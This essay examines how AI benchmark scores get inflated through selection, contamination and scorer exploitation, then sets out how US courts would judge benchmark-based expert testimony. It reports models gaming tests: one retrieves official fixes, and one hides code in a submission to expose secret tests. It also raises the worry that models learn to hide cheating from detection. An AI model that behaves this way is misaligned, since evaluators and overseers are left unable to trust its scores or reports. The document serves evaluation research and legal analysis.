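The figure of 11 points comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from this noise.

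The Arena's operators estimate that luck alone adds about 11 points to the best score from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions in one case and about 50 points from 20 in another. Testing more versions can't reduce the expected maximum, so the simulations must have used different assumptions. The operators also point out that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. The operators' estimate of the effect of luck alone is therefore more believable, at least for models with thousands of votes.

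Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If σ is the standard deviation of the random errors and τ is the standard deviation of the true levels, the winner's expected lead over the average version is

c√(σ² + τ²)

where c is the multiplier from the table. A share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of this lead is luck. With 27 versions and σ and τ both equal to 11 points, the expected lead is 31 points, half of it luck. Outsiders can't make this calculation for Llama 4, because neither Meta nor the Arena has published the private scores.

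The two sides also dispute whether every developer knew about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that only a few companies used it heavily, while the operators say their policy has been public since March 2024 and open to all. Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Equal access would be fairer to companies, but the best of 27 scores would still be too high on average.

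The same arithmetic applies to a refusal test. Suppose a developer has 27 candidate versions of a chatbot, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests each on 400 requests. The average version fails 8 times. The version with the fewest failures fails only about 3 times on average, so the developer could announce a failure rate of 0.75% for a model that is no safer than the others. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since Singh and colleagues describe choosing between several final candidates as very common in model development.

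### Learning the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. In each problem, the model must fix a bug that a person has already fixed, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. Developers widely used it to report progress until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it.

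OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the instructions. For example, one problem's tests accepted only code containing a function named get_annotation, although the problem could be solved in many ways. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the instructions, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

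The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those 82 couldn't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

Models already knew details of some problems and their repairs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in up to 15 messages. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, recalled the text and the line numbers of the repair. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the instructions left out, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled it from the software's release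 notes.

Faulty tests therefore make the score too low, while contamination makes it too high. A faulty test fails a good programmer who has never seen the official repair, but may pass a model that has memorized that repair. The 31 surprising successes account for about 6 percentage points, which is roughly how much memorization could have added to the score on these problems. The audit doesn't establish the total effect, because a model may also have memorized a repair that it could have produced without memorizing it.

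OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Over eight months, the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public problems. An automated process supervised by researchers flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some of the faults lower scores, as before, but others raise them because the tests are too weak to detect an incomplete repair. OpenAI warns that such flaws can distort safety cases, since it uses capability measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs.

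#### Exposure without copying the answers

Training on material similar to a test can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't seen the exact test items. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training material came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with answers graded by a language model. The copy trained on no Arena material won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

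Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of one set of data. But the training may instead have made the model better at answering the sort of question people ask chatbots, which MMLU doesn't test. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to test the models on new questions from people who don't use the Arena. The Arena's operators also object that ArenaHard involves no human votes and so can't show what would happen on the Arena itself.

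Some questions repeat even on a leaderboard that collects new ones every day. Of the December 2024 Arena prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in its January 2025 prompts. Developers who received one month's prompts could therefore prepare for some of the next month's.

### Exploiting the scorer

Some models look for the answer during the test. The official fixes for SWE-bench problems are on the public web and sometimes in the project history supplied with the task. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the official fix in 63% of its successful solutions to SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

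The number of suspicious solutions overstates how much a model depended on them. Retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those problems without looking up the answer. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score reportedly fell by a similar amount.

In a more troublesome case, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it tries to exploit bugs in the test or use forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task, it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted source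 code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about the tasks where Sol cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have solved them honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well on them as on similar tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol could have solved them all honestly |

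The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. That method is right for a customer who wants honest work, but it can mislead someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved, and counting that as failure lowers the estimate and makes the model seem less dangerous.

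METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in capabilities. This is reasonable, since a sudden jump to 270 hours would be surprising. But the other benchmarks may have similar weaknesses, so their agreement would be more reassuring if evaluators had checked each one for cheating.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. But METR also warned that a future model with less visible misbehaviour might just have learned to avoid detection. Goodhart's law also applies to the rate of detected cheating, so a developer that trains its model to lower this rate may get a model that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better.

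### Safety tests

The requests in HarmBench and many other safety benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model to refuse them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the filters tested, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

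Chance can't explain gaps this large, but contamination may not be the main cause. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed harmful requests in a context that made them harder to recognise. A filter that had never seen any of the prompts might also have done worse on the new set. The comparison does show that accuracy on well-known attacks can be a very poor guide to accuracy on disguised ones. Measuring the effect of contamination would require new prompts that are as openly harmful and as difficult as the old ones.

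Developers can also raise a refusal score by changing the wording of answers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about 30 standard phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Under this rule, training a model to begin every answer with an apology would remove nearly all the recorded failures. The rule also counts a firm refusal as a failure if it uses none of the listed phrases. The study shows that researchers still use such scoring, but it didn't measure how many errors result.

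A language model grader is harder to fool in this way, but a cautious tone may still influence its grades. The Arena result for Llama 4 shows that style can change how human voters rank answers. An evaluator can check a safety grader for the same weakness by adding warnings and polite phrases to answers without changing the harmful content. If the grades improve, the grader is partly scoring tone, and training a model against it will make the model more polite rather than safer.

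Some tests reward inaction. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged. The problem is worse in safety tests because an agent that never acts does no harm. Evaluators should therefore include a do-nothing agent in the comparison, since a score barely above that agent's is little evidence of safety.

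### Hidden prompts and AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed its AILuminate safety benchmark to be hard for developers to memorise. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of the prompts. MLCommons keeps the other half and the models that grade the answers hidden for official tests. A tested system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

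Evaluators can detect memorisation by comparing a system's failure rates on the practice prompts and the hidden ones. If it fails 0.5% of the practice prompts but 3% of the hidden ones, it has probably memorised the practice prompts. Similar rates would rule out most memorisation, but not tuning to AILuminate's style, since the same process produced both sets. A system could learn to refuse single messages written in that style and still fail in a long conversation. Evaluators would need prompts from a different source to detect this.

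Prompts also may not stay hidden after the first test. If a model runs on its developer's computers, evaluators have to send the prompts there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who connect their own models to the Arena this way can collect every prompt those models receive. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the prompts. Evaluators can also avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but many companies won't hand over a model.

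Keeping the test prompts secret also doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a system and choosing the one that scores best. Suppose a benchmark awards its top grade for fewer than 12 failures on 12,000 hidden prompts, a rate below 0.1%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of earning the grade. If the developer could submit 27 versions with that same failure rate, there would be about a 78% chance that at least one would earn it. The organisers therefore need to limit the number of attempts or publish them all.

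Hiding a benchmark's items also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems, the tests and the official repairs. A hidden benchmark might contain just as many faults without anyone outside noticing. An independent auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could check a sample of the prompts and grades.

### Fresh items, outside testers and complete reporting

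Another defence is to replace the items regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes an automated way to do this. Known attack methods generate many candidate prompts against a small group of development models, and a selection procedure keeps an effective subset. The prompts also worked on 13 models not used to create them. Running the process again produces a new edition of the benchmark with little human effort.

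A new edition of a benchmark makes memorising the old one less useful. But each edition may be easier or harder than the last, so a developer's failure rate could fall because the prompts are easier rather than because the model has improved. Evaluators can check this by testing some older models on both editions. If those models also fail less often on the new edition, its prompts are probably easier. The attack methods can also become familiar, and new prompts made with the same methods would then give little protection against gaming.

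Outside testers can prevent some kinds of cheating. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and with all project history later than the reported bug removed. This stops a model from looking up the fix during the test, though it may still remember the fix from training. Outside testers can also be less independent than they appear. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

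Complete reporting is the most direct defence against selection. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can estimate how much of it might be luck.

Under LMArena's (2025) rules, companies can still test several versions privately, but a released model's score stays preliminary until it has enough new votes. New votes are a sound remedy because they can't have influenced the choice of version. If the Arena combines them with the old votes, however, they correct the score slowly. For example, if luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 old votes, adding 2,000 new votes would reduce that excess only to about 7 points, while using the new votes alone would remove it.

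A developer can apply the same remedy to a safety test by testing the chosen version on a second set of requests that nobody used to choose it, and publishing the second result. In the example with 27 chatbots, the version that failed 3 times in 400 would on average fail 8 times on the second set.

### Gaming and honest improvement

The Arena's operators rejected the criticism, arguing that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. This is a fair point if votes reflect what people need from a chatbot, because tests are meant to help developers find and correct their models' failures. But users also liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release, so higher approval doesn't guarantee a better model.

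Training on a published list of attacks can likewise make a model safer, because people copy attacks from the internet. The developer can truthfully claim that its model resists the published attacks, but it is gaming the benchmark if it uses the same score to claim that the model resists attacks in general. Several kinds of evidence can help test the broader claim.

| Check | Expected after an honest improvement | Expected after gaming |
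|---|---|---|
| New requests of the same kind and difficulty | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from memory or luck |
| The same requests with a different format or grader | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from wording or style |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | The model still answers them | The model may refuse many of them |
| Misbehaviour in real use | It becomes less common | It hardly changes |

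The checks are most informative when evaluators apply them to the model before and after the change. Suppose training reduces a model's failure rate on published attacks from 10% to 2%. On new attacks, the old version fails 12% of the time and the trained version 9%. The new attacks are slightly harder, since even the old version fails more often on them. Training removed 8 percentage points of failures on the published attacks but only 3 on the new ones, so a little over a third of the improvement carried over. The improvement is real, but a developer that reported only the fall from 10% to 2% would greatly exaggerate how far it extends.

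## Frye, Daubert and Joiner: how courts judge an inference from a test

An expert witness who cites a benchmark score in an American court usually uses it to support a conclusion about a particular product or event. If the other side objects, the judge decides whether the jury may hear that conclusion. In states that use the *Frye* standard, the judge considers whether the relevant scientific field accepts the method. Federal courts and most states use the *Daubert* standard or something close to it, which requires the judge to assess whether the method is reliable and has been reliably applied to the case. In the leading cases, which concern blood pressure, birth defects, lung cancer and a burst tyre, experts drew conclusions about one thing from observations of another, as an expert does with a benchmark score.

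### Frye and general acceptance

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an early lie detector. A psychologist had measured James Frye's blood pressure while questioning him about a murder, and concluded from the readings that Frye's denial was truthful. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes an effort that raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear the result. The appeals court agreed, because the test had not gained "general acceptance" in its field.

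The court doubted that a rise in blood pressure showed that a person was lying. Doctors already measured blood pressure routinely, and the measurement was sound, but nobody had established that it reflected deception, the construct the test was meant to measure.

The fourth edition of the federal courts' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* opens with the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), which compares a judge's task under *Frye* to counting heads in the scientific community. This spares the judge from evaluating the science, but the result depends on whom the judge counts. An article from the Justice Speakers Institute makes this point about facial recognition, distinguishing acceptance by researchers from adoption by police forces. Similarly, even if every large AI developer published its score on a benchmark, that wouldn't prove that researchers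 who study measurement accept the benchmark.

### Daubert: birth defects and the requirement of fit

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal and cell studies, the drug's chemical similarity to substances known to cause defects, and a reanalysis of earlier patient studies. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The trial judge excluded the families' experts because their field did not generally accept such methods as proof of causation.

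In 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously held that general acceptance was not the only test under the Federal Rules of Evidence. It made the judge a "gatekeeper" who must ensure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable, and it offered five factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
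- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards that control its use;
- how widely the scientific community accepts it.

The list is flexible, and no single factor decides the matter. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that the decision required judges to become "amateur scientists".

The Court also required the testimony to "fit" the dispute. In its example, a study of the phases of the moon could help show whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there were good grounds for linking the moon to such behavior. The Court wrote that "scientific validity for one purpose is not necessarily scientific validity for other, unrelated purposes." Cronbach and Meehl had made much the same point about psychological tests.

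The Supreme Court left the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply the new standard to the Bendectin evidence. The Ninth Circuit excluded the experts again in 1995. According to the National Academies, the experts had done their research for the litigation, had not had it peer-reviewed, and had not explained their methods. Under the ruling, an expert without independent research could instead cite an objective source, such as a scientific article or a professional association's policy, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists used the same methods.

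The Ninth Circuit also found that most of the testimony did not fit. The families had to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these particular defects. If a drug multiplies the risk of a defect by R, the share of cases among exposed children that would not have occurred without the drug is

(R − 1) / R

on the simplest assumptions. This share exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. For example, if a drug raised the number of defects from 10 to 15 in every 10,000 births, it would account for 5 of the 15, or a third. None of the families' experts on patient studies claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Their evidence might have supported the claim that the drug can cause birth defects, but the families had to prove that it did so in their case.

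### Joiner: mice, men and the analytical gap

Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often put his hands and arms into the cooling fluid of transformers. Some of the fluid contained hazardous chemicals called polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). In 1991 doctors diagnosed him with small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, and his experts argued that PCBs had helped the cancer develop.

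The experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after exposure to PCBs. According to the opinion, the researchers injected massive, highly concentrated doses into the animals' abdomens or stomachs, whereas the fluid Joiner handled generally contained at most 500 parts of PCBs per million. The mice developed a different kind of tumour from his, and no study had shown that PCBs cause cancer in adult mice.

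There were also four studies of people. Researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected among former workers at an Italian factory, but saw no grounds for linking them to exposure in the plant. An increase in lung cancer deaths among workers at an American PCB factory was not statistically significant. A study of Norwegian cable workers was about mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. People in a Japanese study had been exposed to PCBs, but they had also eaten toxic rice oil and been exposed to many other possible causes of cancer.

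Joiner's side argued that animal studies can be a proper basis for an expert's opinion. In 1997 the Supreme Court replied that the issue was whether his experts had explained how these particular studies supported their conclusions about him, and they had not. According to ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, the Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The judge need not accept a connection supported only by the expert's assertion, or *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it").

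In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to focus on methods, not conclusions. It made that division less strict in *Joiner*, since an expert can use a respectable method and still draw a conclusion that the method does not support. But the Court held only that the trial judge had not abused his discretion in excluding the testimony. Another judge might have admitted the same testimony and been upheld on appeal.

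#### How experts bridge the gap

Two appeal decisions in the National Academies' chapter show what can make an extrapolation acceptable. In *Lust*, an expert inferred from studies linking the fertility drug Clomid to some birth defects that it had also caused a different defect. The court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because he could point to no recognised group of scientists who reasoned this way. In *Kennedy*, studies linked a cosmetic collagen product to diseases similar to lupus but not to lupus itself. The expert there also had evidence that the product made the body produce the antibodies characteristic of lupus, and the appeals court held that his reasoning was good enough for a jury to hear.

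An expert can also apply a reliable test in a field where nobody has shown that it works. In *Braun*, an asbestos specialist tested a dead man's lung tissue with a method he normally used on building materials. Specialists in human tissue used other methods and had found none of the type of asbestos at issue. The asbestos specialist found some, but admitted that his test's high temperature could change the sample's chemistry. The court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

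Justice Stevens dissented from this part of *Joiner* and raised a serious objection to judging each study separately. He thought that several studies could together support a conclusion even if none did so alone. In *Milward* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted such reasoning from an expert who had linked benzene to a type of leukaemia by comparing possible explanations and considering several bodies of evidence. The disease was so rare that researchers could hardly have run a study large enough to settle the matter.

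Combining evidence helps most when the studies have different weaknesses. Ten benchmarks of single English prompts all leave out long conversations, so good scores on all ten would provide no more evidence about long conversations than a good score on one.

### Kumho Tire and the current Rule 702

In *Kumho Tire* (1999), an expert wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tyre to burst. He used his own four-part test to check for under-inflation, and ruled it out even though some of the signs were present. He relied on his experience as an engineer, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether *Daubert* applied to his testimony. It held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, although the five *Daubert* factors may not suit every field.

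An expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as a practitioner in the field. The tyre expert had once worked for Michelin, and the Court observed that no one claimed he would have reached this conclusion on these grounds in a report to Michelin. Testimony about benchmarks can usefully be compared with developers' own reports in the same way. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. An expert who treated them as the error rates in ordinary traffic would be less careful in court than the company is in its own publications.

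Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the requirements of all three Supreme Court cases. Under the wording in force since 1 December 2023, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, a qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that" four conditions hold:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact", usually the jury, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
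- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods";
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case at hand.

Many courts had misapplied the existing burden of proof by treating gaps in an expert's data, or mistakes in applying a method, as matters for the jury. The National Academies call such rulings an abdication of the judge's role. A judge must now find that each disputed condition is more likely than not met before the jury hears the opinion. The judge need not find the opinion correct, so two experts who disagree can both satisfy the rule.

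The other change was to condition (d), which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods. It now refers to the opinion itself, so that judges will check whether an expert claims more than the method allows. Concern about forensic witnesses prompted the change. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, co-chair of a project for the President's science advisers, asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in the rule so that it would have an occasion to issue guidance on forensic evidence. The committee could not do that, but it later took up the problem of experts overstating their conclusions.

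A judge can stop an expert from overstating a conclusion without excluding the expert. In *Glynn* (2008), a firearms examiner wanted to link a bullet to the defendant's gun. The judge let him say only that the link was "more likely than not", because his subjective method couldn't support greater certainty. A judge could likewise let a benchmark expert testify about what happened in the test, but not about what would happen elsewhere.

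### States that still use Frye

State courts apply their own rules of evidence. California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington are the largest states that still use *Frye* or a variant of it. Florida and New Jersey have recently moved to standards like *Daubert*'s, so the same expert could face different tests in Illinois and Florida.

The *Frye* states also differ in how closely they examine an extrapolation. In *Donaldson* (2002), parents in Illinois blamed coal tar for their children's neuroblastoma, a rare cancer. Their experts extrapolated from research on similar but not identical subjects. The Illinois Supreme Court held that *Frye* concerned the method and not the conclusion, and left the weaknesses of the extrapolation to the jury.

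California and New York come closer to *Joiner*. Under *Sargon* (2012), Californian judges must exclude speculative expert opinions, even if the expert uses no new scientific technique. In *Cornell* (2014), New York's highest court quoted *Joiner*'s phrase about an analytical gap when it rejected testimony that mould had caused a tenant's illness. A lawyer who plans to rely on a benchmark in a "*Frye* state" therefore needs to know which other rules that state's judges apply.

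### Tests under substantially similar conditions

A separate rule applies when a party offers an experiment to show what happened in a particular event. Suppose a driver says that her brakes failed on a wet hill, and the manufacturer offers a film of the same model stopping on a dry, level track. To use the film as evidence that her brakes worked, the manufacturer must first show that the test conditions were substantially similar, though not necessarily identical, to those of the accident. Once the judge finds them similar enough, the driver can point out the remaining differences to the jury.

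Courts are less strict about an experiment that only illustrates a general principle, such as how anti-lock brakes work. If the manufacturer shows a film for that purpose, it can't then treat the film as a re-enactment of the accident. The purpose of the evidence matters for benchmarks too. An expert might use a few test items to illustrate how refusal training works, but an expert who says that the test shows how a chatbot treated a particular user is offering something much closer to a re-enactment.

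The rule doesn't depend on general acceptance, so it could matter most in a state where *Frye* is otherwise easy to satisfy. A test would match a real conversation most closely if it used the same version of the model, with the same system prompt, filters, settings and earlier messages. Even that test can fail to match real use. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 answered its own past conversations again, some kinds of misbehaviour occurred at a different rate than in ChatGPT.

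### A 95% refusal score in a teenager's case

Courts have largely not settled how these rules apply to a benchmark score. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) found few if any published decisions that examined the admissibility of AI evidence in depth. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, still describes the case law as limited. The following case is invented, and its likely outcome is an inference from decisions about other kinds of evidence.

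Parents sue a developer because its chatbot encouraged their 15-year-old daughter to follow a dangerous diet. The developer's expert reports that the model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests on a benchmark and concludes that the chatbot was safe for her.

| | Benchmark | The daughter's use |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One message | Up to 200 messages in a conversation, over four months |
| Language | English | English mixed with Spanish |
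| Content | Openly harmful requests | Talk about school, friends and food that slowly turned to fasting |
| Software | Model alone | Model with a system prompt, filters and a memory of earlier chats |
| What counts as failure | Answering a request it should refuse | Encouraging a harmful plan |

#### Testing

Anyone with access to the model can repeat the benchmark, which favours the expert. But the disputed theory is that a model that scores 95% is safe for a teenager in long conversations. The expert could test that theory by measuring how several models behave in such conversations and comparing the results with their benchmark scores. The National Academies note that courts sometimes exclude experts who could have tested a theory but did not. In one case, experts claimed that wood could catch fire at far lower temperatures than usual, and the court excluded them because nobody had tested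 the theory sufficiently.

#### Rate of error

The expert can calculate the benchmark's sampling error. If the 1,000 requests are independent draws from a larger pool, the true refusal rate in that pool is probably between about 93.5% and 96%. The expert can also measure the grader's error rate against human experts. But the error rate of the conclusion is how often a chatbot with such a score harms a teenager, and the expert has no data on that.

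The score might even hurt the developer's case. If each harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who made 14 such requests would have about an even chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.95^14 = 51%). After 60 requests, the chance would be about 95%. Messages in one conversation are not independent, and this girl may have made few requests that resembled the test items, so these figures are not estimates of what happened to her. They show how weak a claim of safety based on a 95% score can be, even if the model does exactly as well in use as it did on the test.

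An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Grimm and colleagues give the example of a voicemail transcript with 100 of its 120 words right, an accuracy of 83%. That may be enough to understand the message, but a phone number with one wrong digit in six is useless. If the benchmark contained 50 requests about eating disorders, the model could fail all of them and still score 95%. The parents' lawyer should therefore ask for the results on each topic.

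#### Peer review

A scientific conference may have reviewed and published the paper that introduced the benchmark. This counts in favour of the test, but the reviewers assessed only the claims in the paper. If the paper doesn't cover long conversations, its publication doesn't support the expert's claims about them. The parents could also cite published reviews of benchmarks, including the finding that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on single exchanges.

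#### Controlling standards

The expert can support the score by documenting the model version, settings, prompts and marking instructions. Finding a standard for interpreting the score is harder. NAAIMES's best-practice document does not provide one, and no recognised rule makes 95% a passing mark for teenagers.

Standards are also supposed to prevent gaming. In an article for judges and lawyers, Judge Grimm and two computer scientists discuss Goodhart's law and warn that if a benchmark is public or used repeatedly, AI systems will evolve to do well on it instead of on the general problem, whether or not anyone intends this. They compare such a benchmark to a college exam whose questions the students have already seen. They also cite cars that passed emissions tests by behaving differently during them.

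In the invented case, a judge could ask whether the 1,000 requests were public before the developer trained the model, how many versions the developer tested and whether an outsider ran the final test. Good answers would make the 95% more credible, but the benchmark would still differ from the girl's conversations. Grimm and colleagues want independent testing of AI tools but add that one must still consider carefully whether the results transfer to the problem at hand.

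#### General acceptance

The expert could probably find many researchers who use refusal benchmarks to compare models. The expert would have much more trouble finding a field that accepts one refusal score as a measure of how safe a chatbot is for a particular group of users. Even if a field accepts the benchmarks for comparing models, that does not establish that it accepts them for estimating a level of safety.

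#### Fit

The mismatch is greatest here, because the parents complain of encouragement over months and the benchmark measured refusal of single requests. Baker and Hobart suggest that judges ask whether a party is using an AI model for the purpose its makers designed it for. Judges could usefully ask the same question about a test.

The score could still fit another part of the case. If the parents alleged that the developer had released its model without any safety testing, the score would be direct evidence against that allegation. It might also help show what the developer knew at the time. A judge could admit it for those purposes and still exclude the claim that the chatbot was safe for their daughter.

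### Where Frye and Daubert may part

A judge in a strict *Frye* state could describe the expert's method as "sending prompts to a model and counting the refusals". The field generally accepts this method, so the testimony would pass the *Frye* test. Under *Donaldson*'s reasoning, the jury would then consider the jump from single prompts to months of conversation as a weakness, and the judge might never examine it.

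The parents' lawyer would describe the method more narrowly, as inferring safety in long conversations from the refusal of single prompts. Few researchers accept that inference, so under this description the testimony should fail. The original *Frye* decision supports the narrower description, because the court looked beyond the blood pressure reading to what was inferred from it. The outcome under *Frye* may therefore depend less on how many experts accept benchmarks than on which step the judge treats as the method.

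Under Rule 702, the judge must also examine the extrapolation. As it stands, the testimony resembles that in *Joiner*, because the expert draws a conclusion about one setting from data about another without explaining how the data support it. The judge would most likely let the expert describe the test and its result but not testify that the chatbot was safe for this girl.

Better evidence could change that. Suppose the expert had also tested the full system in 2,000 long conversations, based on what teenagers actually write and graded for encouragement as well as refusal. Suppose too that several earlier models with low failure rates in those conversations had low rates of harm after release. The parents could object that few of the test conversations mixed English and Spanish, or that none lasted four months. A judge could reasonably find the opinion reliable enough to admit and leave those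 objections to cross-examination, which *Daubert* recommends for "shaky but admissible" evidence.

Judges could disagree about a wide range of cases between these two. An expert with 200 long conversations, all written by adults pretending to be teenagers, might satisfy one judge and not another. Appeals courts review such rulings only for abuse of discretion, so both rulings could stand. It is therefore risky for a developer or a claimant to assume that one ruling on a benchmark settles the next case.

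### A low score as proof of a defect

Suppose instead the model refused only 600 of the 1,000 requests, and the parents' expert concludes that the chatbot was defective and that the defect harmed their daughter. The gap between the test and the girl's conversations is the same as before, so a judge who excludes the developer's inference from a high score should be equally wary of the expert's inference from a low one.

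The 400 failures do prove that the model can give harmful answers, at least in the form the expert tested. But the parents hardly need a benchmark to show this if they have the transcript of their daughter's conversations. The score would be more useful for showing that the developer knew, or should have known, about the problem before release.

Goodhart's law is a smaller worry here, since developers have little reason to make a refusal score look worse. The parents' expert does, and could run 20 benchmarks and report only the worst result. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often rank models quite differently, so each side may be able to find one that suits it. The National Academies cite a 2024 decision holding that an expert who relies on one study and ignores contrary ones without good reason lacks sufficient facts or data. Both sides' experts should therefore report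 every benchmark they ran.

Claimants who allege a design defect often have to show that a safer design was feasible. Courts tend to exclude experts who propose an alternative that nobody has built or tested, although testing is not an absolute requirement. Software alternatives are often inexpensive to test. If a stricter filter reduced the failures from 400 to 100 on the same requests, it would have prevented at least 300 of the original 400, or 75%. If it reduced them only to 250, the test would show that it had prevented at least 150, or 37.5%, which is not enough to establish that it would more likely than not have prevented a given failure. The filter may also block harmless requests, so the expert would have to measure that too.

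Like the calculation about Bendectin, this helps the parents only if the figures apply to their daughter's case. A more convincing test would run her conversations through both designs. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the expert should generate each reply many times. If the original design encouraged the diet in 80 of 100 attempts and the stricter one did so in 10, the parents would have evidence about what she typed and the safeguard they say was missing. They would need access to the version she used, which the developer may have withdrawn.

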